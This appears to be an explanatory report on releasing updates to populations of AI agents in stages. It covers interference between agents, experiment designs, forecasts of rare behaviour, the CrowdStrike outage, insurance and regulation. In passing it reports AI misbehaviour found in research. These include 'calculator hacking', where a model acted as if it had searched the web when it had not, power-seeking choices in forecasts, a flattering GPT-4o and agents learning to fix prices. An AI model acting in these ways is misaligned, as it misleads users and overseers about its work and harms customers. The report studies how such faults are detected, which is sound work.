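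| Stage | Agents updated | Share of an agent's contacts on the new version | Does the failure occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% | No |
| 5% | 50,000 | 5% | No |
| 25% | 250,000 | 25% | Yes |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% | Yes |

The failure first appears at the third stage, when 250,000 agents have received the update. Smaller steps would help only a little, because even if the company moved up one percentage point at a time, it would have to update 200,000 agents before the failure could appear. Waiting longer at 1 percent would not help, because the failure does not exist at that stage.

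The 25 percent stage can mislead engineers too. If the failure also harms agents on the old version, engineers have to compare each stage with the previous one, as well as comparing the new version with the old.

### Updating a whole group at once

The company could instead start by updating 10,000 agents that deal mostly with each other, such as all the agents at one large employer. If these agents never deal with outsiders, all their contacts run the new version, and the failure can appear at the first stage.

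Few groups are that separate. If 60 percent of an agent's dealings are with colleagues in the group, 60 percent of its contacts run the new version, which is still above the threshold. If the share is 15 percent, the failure stays hidden. Outside contacts can also spread the failure beyond the group. In one of the naming games, a single committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to change everyone's convention.

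The group also needs its own copy of anything the whole fleet shares. For example, the shared tool that runs at 60 percent of its capacity receives twice as many calls from updated agents. Updating 10,000 agents, 1 percent of the fleet, raises its load only to 60.6 percent, whichever agents are chosen. But if the company gives the group a separate copy with 1 percent of the capacity, the load on that copy reaches 120 percent and the failure appears.

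Statisticians call this method cluster randomisation when an experiment assigns whole groups at random. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) describes its use at Airbnb, where a price change for one home can draw guests away from similar homes nearby. The researchers sorted listings into clusters and divided the clusters into two sets. In one set they randomly assigned the price change to individual listings, and in the other to whole clusters. The difference between the two results estimates how much this interference distorts an experiment that randomises individual listings.

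If 10 percent of the German petrol stations in two-station areas had received the pricing software at random, both stations would have had it in 1 percent of those areas. Assigning it by cluster, to both stations in 10 percent of the areas, would have raised that share to 10 percent with the same number of installations.

Testing an update on whole clusters of agents gives less information than testing it on the same number of agents picked individually, because agents in one cluster tend to have similar results. To estimate the equivalent number of individually picked agents, a standard formula divides the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. With ten clusters of 1,000 agents and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11, so the 10,000 agents provide as much information as about 910 picked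 individually. With a single cluster, engineers cannot tell whether an odd result comes from the update or from the cluster.

A company also has to know which agents deal with one another. An employer may know this about its own agents, but a model provider sees the requests that reach its servers and may not know that two of its customers' agents are negotiating with each other.

### Switching a market back and forth

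A switchback experiment turns a change on and off for a whole system, usually on a random schedule. A delivery company might run the new version of every agent in one city on Monday, return to the old version on Tuesday and Wednesday, and bring the new one back on Thursday. Because all the agents in the city run the new version at the same time, failures between agents can appear. The company then compares the days on the new version with the days on the old one.

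Switching a whole city between the old and new versions exposes everyone there to the new one, although only for a limited time. It also produces less data than the number of tasks suggests, because precision depends on the number of assignments, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020). A city that switches once a day for four weeks provides 28 assignments, even if its agents complete a million tasks. Companies can get more assignments by switching several cities on separate schedules. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that randomise over units (such as cities) and time together, which also makes some spillovers detectable.

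The main weakness of switchback experiments is carryover, where the effects of one period last into the next. If Monday's agents fill a warehouse with unsold milk, Tuesday's agents start with a full warehouse. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) studied systems where past effects gradually fade. They found that the error of a standard switchback shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, whereas without carryover it could shrink with the square root. Halving the error therefore requires an experiment eight times as long, rather than four. Engineers can recover much of the lost precision by discarding data from a "burn-in period" just after each switch.

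Engineers can choose that period well only if they know how long the effects last. The test in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) needs a correct limit on the carryover, and it assumes that nobody changes behaviour in anticipation of a switch. An agent that remembers past negotiations could break the first condition, and so could a group that keeps a new convention after the old version returns. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists several conditions that may make the method unsuitable, including large carryover, complex interactions between users or regions, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems. Many populations of agents have several of these features. The method works best where the damage clears quickly, as with an overloaded tool.

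### Comparing one stage with the next

A staged rollout exposes agents to a different share of updated agents at each stage, so comparing the stages gives information about interference. In the earlier example, a million agents negotiate once a day in random pairs, and two updated agents get stuck in 1 negotiation out of 500.

| Share updated | Stuck negotiations a day | Stuck negotiations per 100,000 updated agents |
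|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 25% | 62.5 | 25 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 |

If the fault were inside single agents, the rate in the last column would be the same at every stage. A rising rate suggests that the agents affect one another. Engineers would hardly notice the rise at 5 percent, because a few cases a day are weak evidence. At 25 percent the evidence is strong, because a constant rate would have produced about 12 cases a day instead of 62. Detection at that stage is late, but 750,000 agents have not yet received the update.

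*Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a statistical test. The test works with an existing testing system, and engineers don't have to specify beforehand how the interference happens. LinkedIn uses it to screen all its marketplace experiments. The test can detect interference, but a company also wants to know how bad things will be when the rollout reaches 100 percent.

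To predict that, *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) fits a curve through the average results at each stage and extends it to the full population. In the negotiation example, a quadratic curve, which allows for interactions between pairs of agents, predicts 1,000 stuck negotiations a day, while a straight line through the 25 percent result predicts 250. The method does not need a map of who deals with whom, but engineers have to choose the shape of the curve. If they have two rival explanations, such as interference within companies and interference between competitors, *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (2023) proposes keeping the one that better explains how results change as the rollout grows.

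Extrapolating the failure rate from early stages doesn't work when there is a sharp threshold. In the 20 percent example, there are no failures at 1 or 5 percent, so any reasonable curve through those points predicts none at 100 percent. It works better to measure something that changes before the failure. The load on the shared tool is 60.6 percent at the first stage and 63 percent at the second. At that rate it would reach 120 percent when everyone has changed, so engineers can stop at 5 percent, before the tool has failed for anybody.

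*Just Ramp-up* (2024) found that combining data from stages that update different shares of the population reduces the error, but much of it can remain if a company caps the share it will risk. Its mathematical analysis also leaves out effects that carry over from one stage to the next, which agents with memories could well have. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) addresses the cap by first choosing a subset of the population and running the rollout only inside it. A company willing to risk 10,000 agents could choose 20,000 that deal mainly with one another, then update 5,000 of them and later raise that number to 10,000. By then it would have updated 50 percent of the subset but only 1 percent of the whole fleet.

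### Simulated populations

A company can also test a new version before any customer has it by giving it to a whole population of agents in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this with all the agents and their infrastructure set up as they will be in use, and letting the agents interact over many rounds, because failures between agents often need time to emerge and spread.

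In a sandbox, engineers can run every agent on the new version at no risk to customers, then repeat the test with 10, 20 or 50 percent of agents updated to look for a threshold. The best evidence for this method comes from the naming games, where simulated groups closely matched games between real models, but deployed agents face far more varied situations. Simulated customers, suppliers and rivals may not behave like real ones, and results from a small sandbox may not hold for a much larger population.

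In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot over six rounds and repeated the experiment 15 times. Each new skill went through a sandbox and then a shadow deployment, in which the new version runs beside the old one without controlling anything. Of the upgrades that made the robot worse, 40 percent looked fine in the sandbox and showed the problem only in shadow deployment. Installing every upgrade without checks gave a slightly higher task success rate, 72.9 percent against 67.4 percent with checks, but 60 percent of activations were unsafe by the last round, compared with none when the checks were used.

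That experiment involved one robot rather than a population. Shadow deployment also misses failures that arise from interactions between agents. Nobody receives a shadow agent's offers or emails, so no other agent can react to them, and two shadow agents could never get stuck in a negotiation with each other.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Some failures stay out of sight because they are rare in each agent. After 900 clean runs, the formula for detecting a fault says only that it probably strikes fewer than 1 run in 300, which still allows 300 cases in 90,000 runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly at Anthropic, get more from a small sample by measuring how close each run came to failing:

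1. They take a sample of queries and estimate, for each one, the probability that the model gives a certain bad answer. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so they can often work this out without waiting for the bad answer to appear.
2. They pick out the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. They fit a line that describes how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and extend it to a much larger number.

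Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the bad answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this method it should shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the bad answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

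Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. They also generated 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, much as different operators might write them, and forecast how likely the model was to choose actions such as seeking power. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in real work.

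Even a margin as wide as a factor of ten is enough to separate a fault that will probably never occur from one that will occur every day. The forecasts assume that queries in use resemble the sampled ones. They extended to at most 1,000 times the sample size, while a large provider answers billions of queries.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a more direct method at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

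Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change, because many rates hardly moved. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors were traced to differences between the test system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

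The method also includes an open-ended search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The team later ran this search on GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and it would have found the problem before release. That is one success in hindsight, and the fault was fairly common. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10 million would have less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

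Researchers have since tried to study the rarest cases without such large samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) split a rare event into several less rare steps. If one prompt in ten makes a model write an unusually long answer, and one in ten prompts similar to those makes it write a far longer one, the chance of the far longer answer is 1 in 100. The method needed as few as 200 trials to estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts came from an artificial process, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat the basic approach of collecting real examples by sampling and training a model on them, which requires finding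 the rare examples first.

All these forecasts treat each conversation as separate, so they cannot reveal a failure that arises between agents. They can still supply one of the inputs for predicting such a failure. For example, if a forecast shows that the new version writes answers twice as long, engineers can calculate the load that a million agents will put on a shared system.

### How operators release agents today

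Published advice for agents closely follows ordinary software practice. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends sending 5 to 10 percent of traffic to a new version and widening the release only when the quality measures look clean. It treats prompt changes as seriously as code changes. A rollback should take less than five minutes, and staff should rehearse it every three months. It should also return the agent to a version that the team has marked as good, since the previous version may itself be only an hour old. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, adds automatic tests of task completion, invented facts and choice of tools, any of which can block a release. (CI/CD is the usual name for automated testing and release.)

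Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, uses staged rollouts for its customer-support agents. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report that new versions start with 1 to 5 percent of customers while staff watch satisfaction, errors, and how often customers need a human. They launched ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, each at 1 percent. The agent's satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points over the old system's. When they moved the agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customer data unless explicitly instructed to, and adding one instruction fixed this. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether they noticed the problem in tests or with live customers.

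Nubank reports improvements but doesn't mention a faulty version that its staged rollout stopped, and AWS gives only a procedure. Qin and colleagues blocked bad upgrades, but in a simulation. Gandalf's record at Azure shows that staged rollouts catch many faults in ordinary software, but there is no comparable public record for agents. This may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, since they rarely write papers about faults they stopped at 1 percent. The public cases from OpenAI and Anthropic involve faults that got through.

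Interference is probably a small problem for Nubank, because its agents talk to customers and not to one another. But they pass hard cases to the same human staff. If a new version doubled the number of hard cases, a 1 percent canary would add 1 percent to the staff's queue, and a full release would double the queue. For agents that deal with one another, AWS's 5 to 10 percent would stay below the threshold in the example above.

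Some proposals limit what the canary may do as well as how much traffic it gets. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists limits on which tools an agent can use and how often, what data it can read, how long it can run and its budget. It suggests that an agent that only summarises documents can start with a share of live traffic, while one that changes records should start in shadow mode or need approval for each action. Nobody has tested the scheme on real agents. Pan's blog post *Why Gradual Rollouts Don't Work for AI Features* recommends starting with suggestions that a person accepts or rejects, then letting the agent act alone when it is confident, and only later giving it full freedom. The post reports that the finance company Ramp did this with an agent that now approves more than 65 percent of expenses by itself, but offers little evidence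 about the faults this approach caught.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm a bad version can do but hides some faults. For example, an agent that may only draft offers can't get stuck in a negotiation. Giving it permission to send them is a new change to the fleet and needs its own staged rollout.

### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Suppose 50,000 agents, 5 percent of the fleet, each send two emails an hour, and an update makes them send customers the wrong price. If it takes a day to notice the fault, the agents will have sent 2.4 million emails by then, and they will send about 8,300 more during a rollback that takes five minutes, AWS's target.

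The usual reply is to put the safeguard before the action. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends separating the writing of a request from the authority to carry it out. For example, a support agent could draft a refund that must pass a separate check before it is paid. A company can also hold payments for an hour so that mistakes can be reversed in that time. Both measures add delay, so they suit payments and deletions better than routine messages.

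Rolling back to the old version can also fail. In the simulated robot experiment, rollback worked in 79.8 percent of the cases where an upgrade went wrong after activation. If an update has rewritten the agents' memories, staff also need a copy of the old memories. Groups of agents that have moved to a new convention may keep it after a rollback, because the old version will follow whatever its partners now do. No published experiment has tested whether this happens in a real rollback.

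### Triggers that reach old and new versions together

A canary compares the new version with the old one, so it reveals little when an event makes both fail. If both models misread a date format that starts in January, or overreact to the same market news, the comparison looks normal. If only the new version has the fault, the event that triggers it may still come after the rollout ends. For example, if a fault appears only on the last day of each month, a ten-day rollout has about a one in three chance of including that day.

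Changing conditions also make the comparison harder to interpret. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. Sadeghian and colleagues add that a retrained model may have learned from the same unusual data that staff are using to judge it.

Engineers can create the event in a sandbox and see what a population of agents does. They can set the clock to the last day of the month or a leap day, replay a past market crash, or change a website's layout. They can also leave a few percent of agents on the old version for some months after the rollout. If the new version then fails at month's end, engineers can see it at once by comparing the two. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share, and engineers can't simulate an event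 that nobody imagined.

### Measures that miss the fault

A staged rollout can detect a fall in quality if someone has chosen a measure that falls with it. Nubank measured satisfaction during its releases and could tell better versions from worse ones. Pan calls gradual rollouts of AI features "closer to theater" because the usual measures can look healthy while the answers get worse. The flattering version of GPT-4o supports that concern about the usual measures, but Pan's conclusion about rollouts goes too far.

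One way to look for such failures is to examine how an agent worked as well as its final answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, repeated failed steps and strange reasoning, along with regular expert checks of a sample. In calculator hacking, for example, the final answer may have been right, and only the record of tool use showed what the model had done.

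Most such checks use another model as the grader. After tuning, Nubank's graders agreed with the majority view of three staff analysts on 73 to 89 percent of the test cases. Grading errors make it harder to detect a difference between two versions. Suppose the share of bad answers rises from 10 percent in one version to 12 percent in the next. With perfect grading, engineers would need about 5,300 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably. With a grader that is right 80 percent of the time on good and bad answers alike, the measured share would rise only from 26 to 27.2 percent, and they would need about 29,000 from each.

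A grader biased towards the new version is a worse problem, because grading more answers doesn't correct the bias. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* simulates 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful, with a grader that rates the new version too highly. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grader's bias made it look like a gain of 0.15. Without a correction, 2,997 of the 3,000 series accepted at least one harmful update. None did when each update also had a separate sample for checking the grader against a trusted standard. But when that sample came from different kinds of task, all 3,000 accepted a harmful update.

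### Which failures does a staged rollout catch?

The table is for a hypothetical fleet of a million agents that each do one task a day. The update goes to a random 1 percent of them, then to 5, 25 and 100 percent, with a wait of a few days after each stage.

| Type of failure | Ordinary staged rollout | What could find it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail at nearly every task | Caught at 1% | A test on a few agents |
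| Each agent makes a plain mistake in 1 task in 1,000 | Caught at 1% | More test runs |
| Each agent makes a plain mistake in 1 task in a million | Caught late, probably after everyone has changed | Forecasts from near misses |
| Answers get slightly worse or more flattering | Not caught, unless a measure covers the fault | Audits of answers and of tool use |
| Two updated agents get stuck with each other | Caught late, at 25% | A separate group, or a simulated population |
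| A convention changes when 20% have the new version | Caught late, at 25% | A separate group, or a simulated population |
| A shared tool overloads when two-thirds have changed | Not caught before the last stage | Measuring the load and scaling it up |
| Agents slowly learn to raise prices together | Not caught | A separate group, watched for a year or more |
| A date or news event sets off the fault | Not caught, unless it falls within the rollout | A sandbox that recreates the event |

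The last column is less certain than the middle one because clusters, switchbacks and comparisons between stages come from online shops, marketplaces and social networks, where people were on at least one side of each transaction. None of the work described here has used these methods to release an update to a population of AI agents that interact with one another.

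## When should an update go to everyone at once, and who decides?

A staged rollout leaves part of the fleet on the old version until it finishes, and sometimes the old version is more dangerous. A defence against a new attack protects only the machines that have it, and a fix for agents that leak customers' data helps only the customers whose agents have received it. CrowdStrike sent its detection rules to everyone at once for this reason, and Cloudflare was strengthening its firewall against a newly disclosed vulnerability when its network failed in December 2025.

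Releasing a fix can also increase the danger for those still waiting for it. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch, work out which flaw the patch closes, and attack machines that don't have it yet. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's July 2024 essay *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* on the blog Schneier on Security, put the fastest attackers' response at 20 minutes but gave no source.

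### What a wait costs and what it saves

Suppose a vendor sends updates to one million machines, each crash costs the owner $500, and one update in 2,000 crashes every machine that receives it. If the vendor sends every update to all the machines at once, a bad one costs 1,000,000 × $500 = $500 million, or an average of $250,000 per update. If the vendor first sends each update to a canary group of 1 percent of the machines and always catches the fault there, a bad update costs 10,000 × $500 = $5 million, or an average of $2,500 per update. The canary stage therefore saves an average of $247,500 per update, so it is worth using unless a faster release would prevent more harm than that.

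The saving is 25 cents for each of the 990,000 machines that wait. This equals the chance of a bad update times the loss from a crash (1/2,000 × $500), so it doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. The vendor can then compare it with the average cost of waiting per machine. If the update blocks an attack that costs $5,000 each time it succeeds, a one-day wait costs more than 25 cents a machine when the attack succeeds on more than one in 20,000 unprotected machines that day.

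The table gives the daily attack rate above which it becomes cheaper to send the update to everyone at once.

| Wait after the canary | One update in 2,000 is bad | One update in 40,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 machine in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 in 833 | 1 in 16,667 |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 139 | 1 in 2,778 |

The right-hand column is close to CrowdStrike's record, since the company had sent out roughly 40,000 releases before the July 2024 failure. One failure is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the rate is about right, waiting a day is hard to justify while an attack is spreading quickly. Waiting ten minutes still does little harm in most attacks, and it would very probably have exposed the July file. For faults of that kind, the vendor will seldom do better by skipping the canary, so the main decision is how long to wait.

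The $500 figure may be too low. Dividing the $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage by 8.5 million machines gives about $635 each, and that estimate covers only the largest US companies. The loss per machine also rises when many crash together, because technicians can't reach them all at once. If a fleet-wide crash cost $2,000 a machine, the break-even figure would be $1 instead of 25 cents.

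If a canary catches only one bad update in ten, it saves 2.5 cents a machine instead of 25. A ten-minute canary will show that an AI agent has started refusing every request, but not that it has become slightly more flattering. A provider with an urgent fix for a dangerous behaviour may therefore do better to restrict or switch off the dangerous function first, then release the repair in stages. xAI disabled Grok in July 2025, and OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions before it returned users to the earlier model. But switching something off is also a fleet-wide change, and Cloudflare's December outage began with one, so it needs a short canary too.

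*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds another argument for speed. Companies rebuild much of the technology around AI agents every few months, so a hidden weakness has less time to cause losses than in a product that stays the same for decades. But each rebuild can also introduce a new fault, and three months was long enough for the defect in Exchange Online to cause a worldwide outage.

### Did hurried patching cause the outages of November 2026?

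In mid-November 2026, Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had system problems within about a week. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks. Deutscher reports that Clayton said organisations were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before, after AI models had found thousands of them. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, gave a similar account. If they were right, the outages would be a warning about the risk of rushing security patches.

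The organisations' own explanations mostly point elsewhere.

| Organisation | Cause given | Does it fit hurried patching? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Clayton said it was patching a vulnerability found with heavy AI assistance | Yes |
| Microsoft (Exchange Online) | A defect in a fix that it had rolled out from July | Poorly, since the fix had been in place worldwide for over three months |
| FAA | Bad installation and configuration of a router | Poorly, since the router was part of a long equipment replacement |
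| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug in on-premises hardware" | Unclear |
| United Airlines and Apple | Technical problems | Unclear |

According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), the NSA outage was the only one of these that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Even for that outage, the evidence is thin. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that multiple patches can cause outages and "I suspect that is what occurred here." The NSA described only a temporary degradation.

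Microsoft first blamed a network capacity upgrade and said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Days later it traced the outage to the July fix, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. Even if that fix closed a security flaw, it was not rushed out in November. The FAA's technician did force an installation through, but he was replacing old equipment, not rushing out a security patch.

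Both sides had reasons to prefer their own account. Companies don't like to admit that they broke their systems by rushing, and Microsoft sells AI products. Mother Jones notes that the Trump administration presented the disruptions as a sign that America was leading the effort to harden its systems. The administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from the programmes of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, which had lost more than 1,000 employees.

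The outages may have had no common cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the writer John Herrman's phrase "lumpy coincidence". If newsworthy outages occurred at random, one a week on average, the chance of five or more in a particular week would be about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17 percent. Reporters also look harder for outages in a week like that. United's outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights, and it might have received little attention in a quieter month.

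The general worry about patching is still reasonable. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age*, a Reuters report, cites the security firm Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an outage, 60 fixes would have a 3 percent chance of causing at least one, and 1,200 would have a 45 percent chance. That rise comes from the number of fixes alone, before anyone cuts a test short. (Companies bundle many fixes into one update, so the real numbers would differ.)

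An operator who has skipped some of the tests has more reason to use a canary, because the patch is more likely to be bad. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells automated security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without the full testing cycle. If rushing made one patch in 200 bad instead of one in 2,000, the canary in the earlier example would save $2.50 a machine instead of 25 cents.

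Most patches aren't that urgent. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026, or 1.4 percent, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. The real number is probably higher because some attacks go unnoticed, and a flaw that nobody is exploiting now may be exploited later. But operators could send the few patches for flaws already under attack through a fast channel with a very short canary, and give the rest a normal wait.

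### Who sets the pace

A vendor usually knows more than its customers about how fast an attack is spreading, but a customer knows better how much harm a crash would do. An update might go to an idle office computer almost immediately but wait much longer for a hospital's server. This is the best argument for letting customers choose. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has let them take detection rules early, late or not at all.

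Federal News Network's *Effective EDR* (2024), an article about security software of this kind, recommends that customers try updates on small pilot groups first and calls the delay "a small price to pay". That is usually true, but it may not be during a fast attack, when a delay can also put other organisations at risk because attackers can use a compromised machine to reach them. Many customers also lack the staff to judge ten or more updates a day, and will keep the vendor's default.

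Microsoft has some power over vendors because their products have to run on Windows. Its certification tests leave out content updates because, according to Federal News Network, vendors release them too often. In June 2025 Microsoft closed part of this gap by announcing that members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partner programme for antivirus companies, must release security updates gradually, through rings, and monitor the results. It also announced an early version of a Windows platform on which these companies could build products that run outside the kernel.

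These conditions bind companies that want to stay in Microsoft's programme, while governments have relied on advice. In October 2024 CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber security agency published *Safe Software Deployment*, a voluntary guide that recommends using an update internally, then releasing it to a small canary group, then rolling it out in a controlled way, with a plan for stopping if something goes wrong. If a vendor ignored the guide, a customer's lawyers might cite it in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

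### Who pays when an update fails

Vendors pay for staging, while customers suffer most of the losses it prevents. Suppose the vendor in the example bears a tenth of its customers' losses through lawsuits and lost business. A canary that saves customers $247,500 an update is then worth only $24,750 to the vendor. If the staff time costs $50,000, the vendor will skip the canary, although its customers would gain about five times what it costs.

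Schneier and Raghavan made this argument a week after the CrowdStrike outage. They wrote that releasing the file to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone would have prevented a major failure, but that an executive would correctly conclude that the market rewards the risk of skipping those stages. They may overstate how long staging takes. They say it can take months for complex software, but a detection rule needs only minutes or hours, and Azure's engineers automated the decisions for more than 300 rollouts a day. They also expected mild penalties, with share prices recovering, class actions settling and insurance reducing the losses, and two years later the courts had made CrowdStrike pay very little.

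Delta Air Lines has the strongest case. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, puts its losses at about $500 million, and is suing CrowdStrike in Georgia. In May 2025 a judge there allowed its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed but dismissed most of its fraud claims. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reported that the court had not yet set a trial date, and that CrowdStrike had countersued, noting that other airlines recovered faster. The trespass claim bears on who decides about updates, because it depends on whether Delta had authorised the change to its computers. The negligence claim could settle whether a vendor must test a configuration update before sending it to everyone.

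Shareholders have done worse in court. They argued that CrowdStrike had hidden its poor testing from investors, and cited former employees who said the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. CrowdStrike's share price fell 32 percent in the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of its value, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (2026). In January 2026 Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, but he allowed them to try to amend it. He questioned two of the company's statements about meeting federal security requirements. He ruled on what CrowdStrike had told investors, not on whether its testing was good enough.

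Pitman had also dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, and the passengers appealed. In September 2026, according to Curley (2026), a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear his proposed class action over expenses and injuries from the outage. The dispute is about the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and lower courts disagree about how broadly it applies. If it blocks claims like his, passengers stranded by a software company's mistake may have no claim against that company under state law.

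So far, airlines and their insurers have borne much of the loss. United put its covered loss at $113.7 million. Its policies required it to pay the first $50 million and provided up to $200 million of layered cover above that. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that, according to United, seven insurers paid their full limits but Homesite refused to pay its $5 million. United sued Homesite in July 2026 and did not sue CrowdStrike in that case.

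United and Homesite disagree about $20.4 million that the airline spent on meals, hotels, transport and other compensation for more than 200,000 stranded passengers. United says the law required these payments and its policy covers them. Most of the insurers accepted the claim, but the dispute shows that a customer can insure against this kind of outage and still spend two years arguing about which costs are covered.

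#### Insuring many AI agents against one failure

Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one event will produce claims from many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for up to $10 million each, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely pay more than $200 million. But if 300 of those companies run agents on the same model, and a bad update to it causes a full claim from each, the insurer owes $3 billion at once.

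According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, some insurers currently exclude large failures at the companies that provide the models, and many limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. Much of the remaining risk falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A business whose agents all fail after a provider's update may therefore find the loss excluded, or end up in a dispute like United's.

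The paper proposes that insurers share data on incidents, track how many of their customers depend on each provider, and model disasters as they already do for hurricanes. It also recommends emergency mechanisms that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely, like trading halts on stock exchanges. It projects that cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Its lead author works for a company that develops a safety standard for AI agents and stands to gain from such a market, but the paper discloses this, and many of the other contributors come from insurers and universities.

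Insurers can lower premiums for customers who install safeguards, as fire insurers did with sprinklers. This works only partly for updates, because a business can pin a model version, keep a second provider and record its agents' behaviour, but it cannot make a provider release changes gradually. Insurers could influence that decision more directly if they covered the providers. The paper suggests a mutual, an insurer owned by its members, for developers of the most advanced AI, though the proposal is meant for much larger catastrophes than a bad update.

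### Must AI companies update their models in stages?

The best starting point is the EU's AI Act, which applies to every sector. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study with funding from Microsoft, describe its main duties:

- Developers of high-risk systems must go through a safety process before anyone uses the system.
- Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model, and give information to companies that build on it.
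- If a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, monitor the model and report serious incidents.
- Organisations that use a high-risk system must oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it may pose a risk.

None of these duties limits how many customers may receive a changed model at once or sets a minimum time for watching the first group. A provider could meet its monitoring duty with a canary release, or by sending the change to everyone at once and monitoring them all.

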